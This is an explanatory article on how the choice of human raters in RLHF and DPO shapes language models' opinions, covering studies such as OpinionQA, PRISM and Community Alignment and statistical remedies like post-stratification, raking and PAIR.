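# Representative rater sampling and group-aware aggregation of preference feedback

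## How the choice of raters shapes a language model

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, much of it from the internet. The resulting model can continue a passage fluently, but it does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers train it further on human judgements. They show people several answers to the same prompt and ask which they prefer. These choices are called preference feedback, and the people who make them are called raters (also labellers or annotators). Training on this feedback is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

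Much of what raters judge is uncontroversial, such as whether a recipe has the right quantities. But people also ask language models about abortion, immigration and gun laws, and a rater's choice between two answers on these topics may depend on the rater's own views. The rater pool (all the people whose judgements are available for training) seldom mirrors the target population (the people whose views the feedback should represent). Researchers have proposed technical remedies, from recruiting raters by quota to using training objectives that protect the worst-served group, and each changes some step of the same basic procedure.

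### From comparisons to behaviour

That procedure took its standard form in InstructGPT, which Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built from OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Contractors first wrote example answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them. Contractors then ranked four to nine machine-written answers to each prompt, which gave up to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. The team used these comparisons, on about 33,000 prompts, to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Finally, the language model generated answers, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

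The link between a rater's choice and a score is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If $r(X)$ and $r(Y)$ are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers X is

$$P(X \succ Y) = \frac{e^{r(X)}}{e^{r(X)} + e^{r(Y)}} = \sigma\big(r(X) - r(Y)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 means an even split, a gap of 1 means that 73% of choices go to X, and a gap of 2 means 88%. Read the other way, the gap is the logarithm of the odds: if a share $p$ of raters prefers X, the matching gap is $\ln(p/(1-p))$. Adding 10 to every score would change nothing, so a reward model's numbers have no meaning except by comparison with each other.

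Training adjusts the reward model's scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, which is large when the model scores the loser higher. If many raters judge the same pair, the total loss is lowest when the gap between the two scores reproduces their split. The reward model therefore learns the vote share of whichever raters are in the pool. In practice the split is rarely visible in the data, since Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each to save money. A minority's preferences then appear as scattered exceptions among similar prompts and look much like mistakes.

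The standard formula also uses a single reward function $r$ for all raters. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out that this assumes all raters share the same underlying preferences, and that ignoring their differences can bias the estimated reward.

The final stage maximises expected reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

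Here $\pi$ is the language model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the first have moved from those of the second. $\beta$ sets how strongly this difference is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that without the penalty, the model can begin to produce kinds of text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or narrow its output to a few high-scoring answers.

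This objective has an exact solution. The ideal trained model gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$: the starting probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. Rafailov and colleagues turned that solution around. If the ideal model follows from the reward, the reward also follows from the ideal model, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term is very expensive to compute, but it is the same for both answers in a comparison and cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is a loss that contains no separate reward model:

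$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones, and makes the largest adjustments for pairs the model currently ranks the wrong way round. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as effective as the reinforcement learning it replaces, and much simpler to run. DPO changes little about how raters influence the model, because it also assumes a single shared preference and uses the same skewed comparisons. It also leaves no separate reward model to inspect.

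### A pool of 100 raters

Suppose a developer hires 100 raters, 80 from group A and 20 from group B, to represent a population split equally between the two groups. Answers X and Y take opposite sides of a contested question. In group A, 70% of people prefer X, compared with 20% in group B.

| | Group A | Group B | Pool (80:20) | Population (50:50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share preferring X | 70% | 20% | 60% | 45% |
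| Reward gap, X over Y | 0.85 | -1.39 | 0.41 | -0.20 |

In the pool, 60% of raters prefer X (56 from A and 4 from B), so the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. In the population, only 45% prefer X, which gives a gap of -0.20. Because the sign is reversed, a model trained on this pool will learn to give the answer that most of the population likes less.

The error of 15 percentage points is the 30-point excess of group A in the pool multiplied by the 50-point gap between the groups on this question. If the groups agreed, the make-up of the pool would not matter, which is why skewed pools can do little harm on recipes and a good deal on politics. Ten thousand raters in the same 80:20 mix would only make the reward model's estimate of 60% more precise. The sign stays wrong until group B makes up at least 40% of the pool.

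Optimisation then magnifies the gap. Suppose the starting model gives X and Y equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the optimum, the odds of X over Y are (0.6/0.4) raised to the tenth power, about 58 to 1, so the model gives X about 98% of the time. If the developer had trained on the population's preferences, the model would give X about 12% of the time. Real training stops short of the optimum and involves far more than two answers, but it can still turn a modest majority among raters into an answer the model gives almost every time. A smaller $\beta$ strengthens the effect, and Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02.

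The developer can intervene at four points in this chain. The first is recruitment, where the developer can hire 50 people from each group. The second is weighting, where the developer can keep the same pool but make the 20 raters from B count for half the total. Either step would bring the estimate to 45%, though that figure still wouldn't show that the groups lean in opposite directions. The third is what the reward model predicts. Predicting separate scores for A and B, or a spread of scores, can preserve the disagreement. Fourth, someone must decide how to combine the groups, whether by averaging them, letting a chosen panel vote, or prioritizing whichever group fares worst. No formula settles this last choice, and Liu and colleagues treat it as the central open problem for statisticians. Before estimating anything, they say, one has to specify whether the target is an average preference,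 a subgroup's, an individual's, or some robust aggregate.

### Comparing a model's answers with a survey

Real rater pools have had unusual demographics. InstructGPT's raters were about 40 contractors hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data company Scale AI. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about three quarters were under 35, none was 65 or older, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree. Roughly half described themselves as Southeast Asian; 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. The raters surveyed for the earlier *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) were more likely to be White and American.

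Ouyang and colleagues also chose these people partly for how closely they agreed with the researchers in ranking outputs and flagging sensitive text, with a soft cutoff at 75%. For legal reasons, they could not hire on demographic criteria. They wrote that the group was clearly not representative of everyone who would use or be affected by the models. They checked whether a second set of contractors, who had produced no training data, also liked InstructGPT's outputs. Because these contractors came from the same vendors, the check could detect dependence on particular individuals but would have missed a bias common to the vendors' workforce.

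Testing whether any of this affects the model's opinions requires a record of what the public thinks. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) uses polls from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. Its dataset, OpinionQA, contains 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew polls conducted between 2017 and 2021, along with the answers of thousands of respondents and of 60 demographic groups among them. Pew supplies a weight for each respondent to correct for sampling bias, but RLHF developers do not normally weight their raters this way.

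The test gives the model a survey question and records the probability it assigns to each answer letter. It then compares this distribution with the distribution of human answers using the Wasserstein distance, which is the minimum total of probability moved, multiplied by how far it moves, needed to turn one distribution into the other. The distance therefore depends on the order of the options. Suppose every respondent answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale. A model that always picks "a fair amount" is one step away and scores 1 - 1/3 = 0.67, while a model that always picks "not at all" is three steps away and scores 1 - 3/3 = 0. The model's representativeness is its average score over all questions, where 1 is a perfect match.

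Santurkar and colleagues compared the opinions expressed by nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of the US public. All 60 demographic groups were closer to the population as a whole than any of the models were, and for most models the mismatch was about as large as that between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Human feedback seemed to make the mismatch worse. Stanford HAI's later policy brief, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), concluded that models with human feedback were less representative of the general public than models without it.

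The group scores in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* show how much text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, differs from davinci, the plain GPT-3 model.

| US group | davinci | text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | -0.111 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | -0.090 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | -0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | -0.053 |
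| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | -0.057 |
| Income under 30,000 dollars | 0.801 | 0.692 | -0.109 |
| Income 100,000 dollars or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | -0.069 |

The best-matched political group changed from moderates to liberals, and the best-matched income group changed from the poorest to the richest. This tilt made the paper well known. But the match also fell for every group in the table, including liberals, which a tilt alone would not cause. Overconfidence is a more likely cause. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 0.99 of its probability on a single option, and no sizeable group of people is that unanimous. When Santurkar and colleagues sharpened the human answers in the same way, so that only each group's most common opinion counted, the model matched liberals and moderates well on contentious topics. It gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%. We would expect this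 if optimisation turns a majority into near-certainty, as in the example of the 100 raters, but the experiment did not isolate the cause.

One can attribute less of this to the raters than the headline result suggests. The effect is not universal, since AI21 Labs' feedback-tuned model barely differed from its untuned version (0.804 against 0.810 for moderates). Two of the OpenAI models in the "human feedback" category, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, were trained on written demonstrations, not comparisons. OpenAI also changed more than the feedback between davinci and text-davinci-003. The liberal, educated profile of the tuned models does match InstructGPT's surveyed contractors, but Santurkar and colleagues warn in a footnote that OpenAI's production data and raters are not public, so nobody can infer the makeup of the rater pool from the results. The survey found no raters aged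 65 or over, but this group's low scores are not clear evidence of the raters' influence, because the group scored poorly with all the models, including those trained without raters.

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compares an Anthropic model's answers with those of survey respondents in different countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, contains 2,556 questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. For each country, the paper measures the similarity between the model's distribution of answers and the respondents' as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares the probabilities option by option and ignores the order of the options. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the USA, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.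 When asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, the model gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it.

The raters who had trained this model to be helpful were mostly North Americans whose demographics roughly matched the US census. So a pool can be fairly representative of one population and still be useless as a sample of another. But Durmus and colleagues also varied the amount of RLHF and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. The first training stage, which used mostly English text, may have already determined this. If so, better sampling of raters can have only a limited effect.

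Asking a model to answer as a member of a group does not solve the problem. In OpinionQA, this modestly improved the match with that group's opinions but left the disparities between groups in place. In GlobalOpinionQA, the model told to answer as someone from Russia called sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable 73.9% of the time, compared with about 31% of actual Russians.

All these models are now several generations old, so the findings should be treated as historical. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared newer models with World Values Survey answers. GPT-5 had the highest average score, 0.8621 on the paper's own scale, and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored lower. Every model still matched some countries much better than others. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) has since examined whose opinions reward models themselves reflect.

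### Opinion shift and quality

Surveys of this kind measure opinion shift, which is a change in the positions a model takes on contested questions. Benchmarks and human comparisons measure quality, which is how helpful, accurate and capable the model's answers are. A remedy for a skewed rater pool is meant to change the model's opinions, but it may also reduce quality, or it may improve quality and leave opinions unchanged, so opinion shift and quality need separate tests.

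Quality alone is hard to measure. Raters strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, but plain RLHF lowered its scores on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation, which Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. Mixing some of the original training text back in recovered most of the loss. Neither the raters' preferences nor the test scores would have shown a change in political leaning. Raters ticked a box when an answer expressed an opinion, but they didn't record which opinion. Santurkar and colleagues measured opinions but not quality.

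A change in a model's tone can also be mistaken for a change in its opinions. Ouyang and colleagues noticed that InstructGPT hedged on simple questions, and suspected that they had caused this by telling raters to reward humility. A model that learns to add "there are many views on this" may still take the same side when pressed.

Matching the public more closely does not always improve a model. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A good model should be able to recognise the misconception, but should not assert it in half of its answers. A perfectly representative pool of raters could make a model worse on such a question. Santurkar and colleagues accordingly offer OpinionQA as a probe and advise against treating it as a score to maximise.

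The share of comparisons a model wins, the most common measure of quality, reflects both how good its answers are and which raters judge them. In the example of the 100 raters, suppose one model always answers X and another always answers Y, and the two are equally fluent and accurate. The X model would win 60% of comparisons judged by the original pool but 45% of those judged by a representative panel. A benchmark of arithmetic problems would show no difference between the models.

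## Recruiting raters to match a census: PRISM

The most direct way to fix a skewed rater pool is to recruit a different one. Polling companies often do this by quota sampling, recruiting people until each demographic category reaches a set share of the sample. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues applied this method to preference feedback in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). In November and December 2023, they hired 1,500 people through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid participants, and recorded 8,011 live conversations between these raters and 21 language models.

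Raters first filled in a survey about their age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education and other characteristics. They also scored how much they cared about various traits in a language model. Nearly everyone wanted factual answers (an average of 89 out of 100), but they disagreed widely about whether a model should reflect their own values (an average of 54).

Kirk and colleagues then asked each rater to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something connected to their values, and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the rater scored each answer by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software stored the position as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to the rater. Raters received no guidelines on what a good answer was. The conversation continued with the highest-scoring model, which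 from then on gave two answers per turn. This produced 68,371 scored answers, each linked to the rater's profile.

### Filling the quotas

Prolific offers UK and US samples that match a simplified census on age, ethnicity and gender. It requires at least 300 people for a representative sample, so Kirk and colleagues opened 300 places in each country. They ended up with 386 raters in the US and 341 in the UK. For the rest of the world, they ran 31 smaller studies, nearly all covering a single country, with at most 100 places per country and equal numbers of men and women where possible. Without limits, a few countries would have filled most of the places. For example, all 6,584 of Prolific's eligible workers in Africa lived in South Africa.

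The two census samples were still skewed. Prolific matches each characteristic separately, so a sample can have the right share of women and the right share of Black people but too few Black women. When a place takes too long to fill, as often happens with people over 65, Prolific gives it to someone from another group. Two cyberattacks also interrupted the conversations. Prolific gave some raters' places to other people, and then the original raters came back to finish.

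To correct this, the researchers worked out how many people the census implied for each combination of age, ethnicity and gender, and removed surplus raters. This left 243 people in the UK and 230 in the US, with each group's share within about 7 percentage points of the census. They could not get much closer because the census shares implied 0.83 of a Black woman aged 18 to 24, and there were no Asian women aged 45 to 54 to add. A smaller sample is also less likely to be typical in education, income or politics, which the researchers had not matched. Post-stratification, which gives more weight to under-represented raters, would have kept everyone.

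Even a perfect match to the census would have covered only people who use Prolific and chose this task. Of the 1,500 raters, 7% were 65 or older, 59% had a university degree and 65% were White. Only 60 were born in Asia, and 47 of the 50 born in the Middle East came from Israel. The pool included 31 Muslims and five Hindus. Because raters had to be fluent in English, 99% of the text is in English.

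Pay may also affect who takes part. Dai (2026) notes in *Who is the public?* that a typical academic study on Prolific pays up to $10 an hour, below the minimum wage in 30 US states. Researchers at a workshop she organised were unsure how this low pay affects who volunteers. PRISM paid £9 an hour, and quotas for age or ethnicity cannot correct for differences between people who will work at that rate and people who won't.

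### What raters discussed and which models they preferred

Raters in PRISM wrote their own prompts, so the make-up of the pool could affect the topics in the data as well as the scores. Kirk and colleagues grouped opening prompts by meaning, and about 70% fell into 22 topics. They then estimated how well gender, age, ethnicity, religion and birthplace predicted a rater's choice of topic, controlling for conversation type. Of these effects, 11% were significant at the 1% level, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Older raters asked more about elections and travel, women asked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues than men did, and Americans asked about abortion more than anyone else.

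People from different groups still asked many of the same questions. In 84% of the small clusters of similar prompts, the raters were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw would be. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious raters asked whether God exists. Even raters who asked the same question differed over which answers they liked.

The second case study ranked the models using 6,669 conversations from 1,246 raters, with equal numbers of each conversation type. It treated any two models that answered the same prompt as opponents. A model's score is the fraction of time it would spend as champion over many rounds. In each round, a random challenger faces the current champion and replaces it with a probability equal to the challenger's share of wins against that champion.

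Kirk and colleagues report that Cohere's Command ranked first overall, Google's PaLM 2 second and GPT-4 ninth. The order changed with the raters. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than it did overall, the smallest Llama 2 model ranked seven places lower among raters from Asia, and Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model ranked seven places higher among raters from Africa. But the regional groups were small. When the researchers drew random samples of 100 people from the whole pool, the top ten models had nearly equal scores, so a seven-place fall among at most 60 Asian raters could easily be chance.

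A preference for a model also does not show agreement with its opinions. Kirk and colleagues found that a refusal to answer lowered a score by about 9 points, a numbered or bulleted list raised it by about 7, and each additional 100 characters raised it by 2.7. These stylistic features explained only about 6% of the variation in scores, but nobody has established how much of the rest came from the positions the models took.

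### Letting a sample choose the model

The third case study tests the effect of sampling most directly. Suppose that a small panel picks one model and everyone else has to use it. How satisfied are they? Kirk and colleagues simulated this with their US sample in four steps:

1. They drew a random panel. Some panels came from the whole sample and had 10, 20, 50 or 100 members. Others had 100 members who were all men, all White or all at least 45 years old.
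2. For each model, they averaged the scores that panel members had given its opening answers. The model with the highest average won.
3. They calculated how the whole sample had scored the winner, and did the same for people who were not men, people who were not White and people under 45.
4. They repeated the draw many times, which gave a range of outcomes for each kind of panel.

PRISM also reports a version in which satisfaction is how often people rated the model highest when they saw it. This version doesn't require two people to mean the same thing by a score of 70.

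PRISM compares panels using first-order stochastic dominance. One kind of panel dominates another if, for every level of satisfaction, it is at least as likely to pick a model that reaches that level. Larger representative panels generally dominated smaller ones, because a panel of ten often picks a model that happens to suit those ten people. For the whole US sample, representative panels of 100 also dominated panels of 100 men. Panels drawn from only one group tended to leave people outside that group less satisfied.

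The all-White panels gave a more awkward result. Judged by the satisfaction of the whole sample, they appeared to do better than representative panels of the same size, but they left non-White people worse off. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that 75% of the population is White, and that two models receive these average scores:

| | White people | Non-White people | Everyone |
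|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 72 | 60 | 69 |
| Model Q | 70 | 64 | 68.5 |

An all-White panel rates P 2 points above Q on average and will usually pick it. A representative panel rates P only half a point higher, so it will more often pick Q by chance. The all-White panel therefore more reliably picks the option with the higher overall average, even though P is 4 points worse than Q for non-White people. A census-matched panel doesn't protect a minority if the developer simply averages the scores.

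No model was every rater's favourite. In the US sample, raters chose the most popular model first 45% of the time when it was among the four answers on screen. That is well above the 25% expected from random picking, but raters still preferred another answer more than half the time. The model might nonetheless have beaten every rival one to one. The UK results followed the same pattern.

The differences between panels were modest, with average scores on Kirk and colleagues' chart roughly between 60 and 75 out of 100. The researchers also drew the panels from the same few hundred people whose satisfaction they measured, which probably makes the large representative panels look better than they are. And because raters chose their own topics, a panel may favour a model for handling those topics well, whatever the raters' opinions. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

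PRISM shows that the make-up of a panel can change which existing model wins. But Kirk and colleagues did not train any models; they describe doing so as the ideal experiment, but beyond the paper's scope. Picking one of 21 finished models is much cruder than adjusting a model's answers through training, so the size of the effect may not carry over. They also did not measure opinion shift. They measured quality by the raters' own satisfaction, which mixes helpfulness, style and agreement. Other researchers have since used PRISM data to train models on panels of raters in their work on Democratic Preference Optimization.

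### Raters can only choose among the answers they see

Training on PRISM has a further problem that better recruitment cannot fix, because raters can only choose among the answers they are shown. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they are grieving. Some people would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would like a secular one. If all four answers on the screen are secular, a religious rater can still choose the warmest or the best written, but a reward model cannot learn from any number of such choices whether the rater would have preferred a religious answer.

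*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025), the source of this example, tested how often the problem arises. The polling company YouGov recruited about 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each national sample matched the population on age, gender, education and region, and the US sample also matched it on race. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts from a set of 60, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing. For each prompt, they picked one of four answers. One was the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The researchers selected and edited the other three so that two took opposite sides on some value and the third was balanced.

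Most of the prompts concerned two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress individual autonomy. On the first dimension, a traditional choice scored 0, a balanced one 0.5 and a secular one 1. The second used the same scale, from 0 for survival to 1 for self-expression. Each person's position on a dimension was the average of their scores, excluding any choices of the default answer.

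The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 models and used GPT-4o to judge which values the answers expressed. On answers with known labels, it was right 80 to 91% of the time. People's positions centred on the balanced answers but spread widely in every direction, while in English nearly all the models' answers fell on the secular and self-expression side. To measure the overlap, Zhang and colleagues took the lowest model score on each dimension and found that only 41% of people were at or above both. This overstates the overlap, since it includes people who are more secular than any of the models.

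Some of the spread among people must be noise, because each position is based on about 14 choices across the two dimensions. But noise would not make 21 models lean the same way. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

Developers normally generate the answers for raters independently and rely on random word choice to make them differ. When Zhang and colleagues generated sets of four answers this way, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer and 30% contained a survival one. If every answer had the same chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, and a developer would need more than 20 answers per prompt for a 60% chance of including one. Making word choice more random did not reliably help, because differently worded answers can express the same values.

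To solve this, they had one model write all four answers together, using the prompt "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%. The prompt named neither value, so the models could already write such answers but rarely did so by default.

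To see whether this affected training, Zhang and colleagues took the opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of answers: the original answers from PRISM's 21 models, answers that Llama 3.3 generated independently, and answers that Llama 3.3 generated together to express diverse values. For each value, the GPT-4o judge marked the answer that expressed it better as preferred. The researchers then trained two Llama models on these preferences with several methods, including DPO, and used the judge to determine whether the trained model or the original expressed the value more strongly.

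With independent answers, the trained models won only about half the time, so they had learned almost nothing. Using PRISM's 21 models instead of one did not solve the problem. With the more varied answers, the trained models won around 70 to 90% of the time. This is strong evidence that uniform answers can prevent an opinion shift, even when all the recorded preferences agree. The evidence about real raters is weaker, because the experiment replaced PRISM's human ratings with the judge's choices and used the same judge to score the results. The win rates also measure only how strongly an answer expresses a value, so a model could win while becoming less helpful or accurate.

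Zhang and colleagues then collected human preferences on more varied answers and released them as the Community Alignment dataset. Each conversation opened with three answers written together and one default answer from Llama. Their comparison with PRISM shows how much larger the new dataset is:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
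| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Median conversations per rater | 6 | 26 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| Raters in demographically balanced samples | 473 | 2,215 |

With ten or more raters on the same prompt, a researcher can see directly how opinion splits. But the full pool of 3,603 raters does not match any census. They came from a data-labelling company that paid $28 to $90 an hour, and are separate from the 15,000 people in the YouGov survey. Zhang and colleagues avoid the word "representative" even for the 2,215 raters in the balanced samples, because they matched these raters only on age, gender and ethnicity.

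## Weighting raters to match a population: PAIR and HUMAINE

Instead of removing surplus raters, as Kirk and colleagues did, a developer can keep everyone and weight them, as polling companies routinely do.

The simplest version is post-stratification. Let $P_s$ be a group's share of the target population and $S_s$ its share of the rater pool. A pool of $n$ raters contains $nS_s$ people from the group, while a pool that matched the population would contain $nP_s$. Each rater from the group must therefore count as

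$$w_s = \frac{nP_s}{nS_s} = \frac{P_s}{S_s}$$

people. In the example of the 100 raters, the weight is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for group A and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for group B. The 80 raters from A now count as 50 people, and so do the 20 from B. The 56 raters in A who prefer X count as 35 and the 4 in B count as 10, which gives X the 45% support it has in the population.

To use the weights in training, the developer multiplies the loss on each comparison by the weight of the rater who made it. The best-fitting reward gap between X and Y then changes from 0.41 to -0.20, so the model learns to favour Y. This works for DPO too, because its loss is also a sum over comparisons. If raters write their own prompts, as in PRISM, weighting changes the mix of topics as well as the mix of opinions.

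Weights can also come from sources other than census shares. Democratic Preference Optimization takes its weights from a lottery, and research on predicting opinion distributions compares population weights with equal weights for every group.

### The cost in precision

After weighting, half of the estimate depends on just 20 people. If one rater from B switches from Y to X, support for X rises by 2.5 points; a switch in A moves it by only 0.6. The effective sample size, from a formula by the survey statistician Leslie Kish, measures how much precision this costs:

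$$n_{\mathrm{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example, the weights add up to 100 and their squares add up to 80 × 0.625² + 20 × 2.5² = 156.25, so the effective sample size is 10,000/156.25 = 64. The 100 raters are about as informative as 64 raters split evenly between the groups. Their random error is 25% larger than it would be for 100 evenly split raters, assuming opinions vary equally within each group.

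That is a good trade on this question because it removes a 15-point error. But if the two groups agree, there is no bias to remove and the weights only add noise. A developer who applies the same weights to every prompt therefore gets more accurate estimates for prompts about politics but less precise ones for prompts about recipes.

### Small and empty groups

The cost rises quickly as a group gets smaller. The table keeps the total at 100 raters and the population split at 50:50.

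| Raters from B | Weight for A | Weight for B | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| 20 | 0.63 | 2.5 | 64 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 10 | 19 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 50 | 4 |
| 0 | - | undefined | - |

If there are no raters from B, the formula divides by zero, and no weight can recover that group's opinions. Small and empty groups are common when a developer combines several attributes. For example, three age bands, four ethnicities and three party affiliations make 36 groups. The developer can merge small groups with similar ones or cap the largest weights, but both bring back some of the bias.

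Raking avoids the problem by matching one attribute at a time. Suppose that half the population is under 50 and 40% has a degree, but 60 of the 100 raters are under 50 and 70 have a degree. The developer first scales the raters' weights to match the population on age, then scales them again to match it on education. The second step disturbs the first, so the developer repeats both until the weighted totals stop changing.

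| | Raters | After matching age | After matching education | After a second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, degree | 40 | 33.3 | 18.8 | 17.6 |
| Under 50, no degree | 20 | 16.7 | 34.3 | 32.4 |
| 50 or over, degree | 30 | 37.5 | 21.2 | 22.4 |
| 50 or over, no degree | 10 | 12.5 | 25.7 | 27.6 |
| Share under 50 | 60% | 50% | 53.1% | 50.0% |
| Share with a degree | 70% | 70.8% | 40% | 40% |

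Raking needs only the population total for each attribute, but it doesn't match combinations of attributes to the population. Some combinations can still be under-represented, as they were with Prolific's separate quotas. If a combination has no raters, raking can't fill it, because it only reweights raters already in the sample.

Multilevel models handle small groups differently, by letting them borrow information from everyone else. In a simple version, the estimate for a group is

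$$\lambda \times \text{group average} + (1-\lambda) \times \text{overall average}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{n}{n + \sigma^2/\tau^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of raters from the group, $\sigma^2$ is the variance among people within a group, and $\tau^2$ is the variance between groups. Statisticians call this partial pooling. Suppose that $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ is 10, and that 1 of a group's 5 raters prefers X, compared with 60% of raters overall. Then $\lambda$ is one third, and the estimate for the group is 47% instead of 20%. The developer can then combine the group estimates using their population shares. This makes the result much less erratic, but it also pulls a small minority's estimated opinion towards the majority's, even when the minority really does disagree.

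### PAIR: copying labels instead of changing the loss

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested whether weighting raters improves a trained model. PAIR, short for Population-Aligned Instance Replication, has three steps:

1. Calculate each rater's post-stratification weight.
2. Multiply all the weights by the same constant to bring them close to whole numbers.
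3. Round each weight and include the rater's labels that many times.

For the 100 raters, multiplying by 1.6 turns the weights of 0.625 and 2.5 into 1 and 4. Each label from group B then appears four times, so both groups supply 80 labels per question. The constant matters because of rounding. Weights of 1 and 1.4 would both round to 1, leaving the imbalance unchanged.

The experiment used real tweets but simulated groups of raters. Eckman and colleagues started with 3,000 tweets. For each tweet, 15 people had judged whether it was offensive and whether it was hate speech. The researchers took 12 of these people per tweet and calculated the share $p$ who had called it offensive. They then simulated a population split equally between two types of people. Type A would call the tweet offensive with probability $p - \beta$ and type B with probability $p + \beta$, with both probabilities kept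 between 0 and 1. They varied $\beta$ from 0.05 to 0.30 and drew random labels to make four datasets, then did the same for hate speech.

| Dataset | Labels per tweet from A | Labels per tweet from B |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Skewed | 6 | 3 |
| More skewed | 9 | 3 |
| PAIR | 6 | 3, plus 3 copies |

If we ignore the limits at 0 and 1, the average label is too low by $\beta/3$ in the skewed dataset and by $\beta/2$ in the more skewed one. At the largest $\beta$, these errors are 10 and 15 percentage points.

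Eckman and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, as a text classifier five times on each dataset. They measured calibration as the gap between the model's average predicted probability and the average share of people who applied the label. For offensive language, this gap grew with $\beta$ in the models trained on skewed data. With PAIR, the gap stayed close to that of the models trained on representative data.

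Accuracy, measured by the F1 score, hardly changed. This score combines the share of flagged tweets that were offensive with the share of offensive tweets that the model flagged. A developer who checked only accuracy could therefore miss that a classifier consistently underestimates how many people would find a tweet offensive.

The results for hate speech were weaker. Only 16.7% of the labels were positive, and PAIR improved neither calibration nor accuracy on the full set. At some values of $\beta$, models trained on skewed data were better calibrated than those trained on representative data. But on tweets where the original raters split between 40:60 and 60:40, PAIR performed about as well as training on representative data for both kinds of label. The choice of raters should matter most on these tweets, though there were only 267 of them for offensive language and 360 for hate speech.

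The calibration measure is also lenient, because a prediction that is 20 points too high for one tweet cancels out one that is 20 points too low for another. The first version of the paper described a stricter measure that compares predictions tweet by tweet, but the researchers had calculated the average. They corrected this after a reader noticed, and put results for the stricter measure in an appendix.

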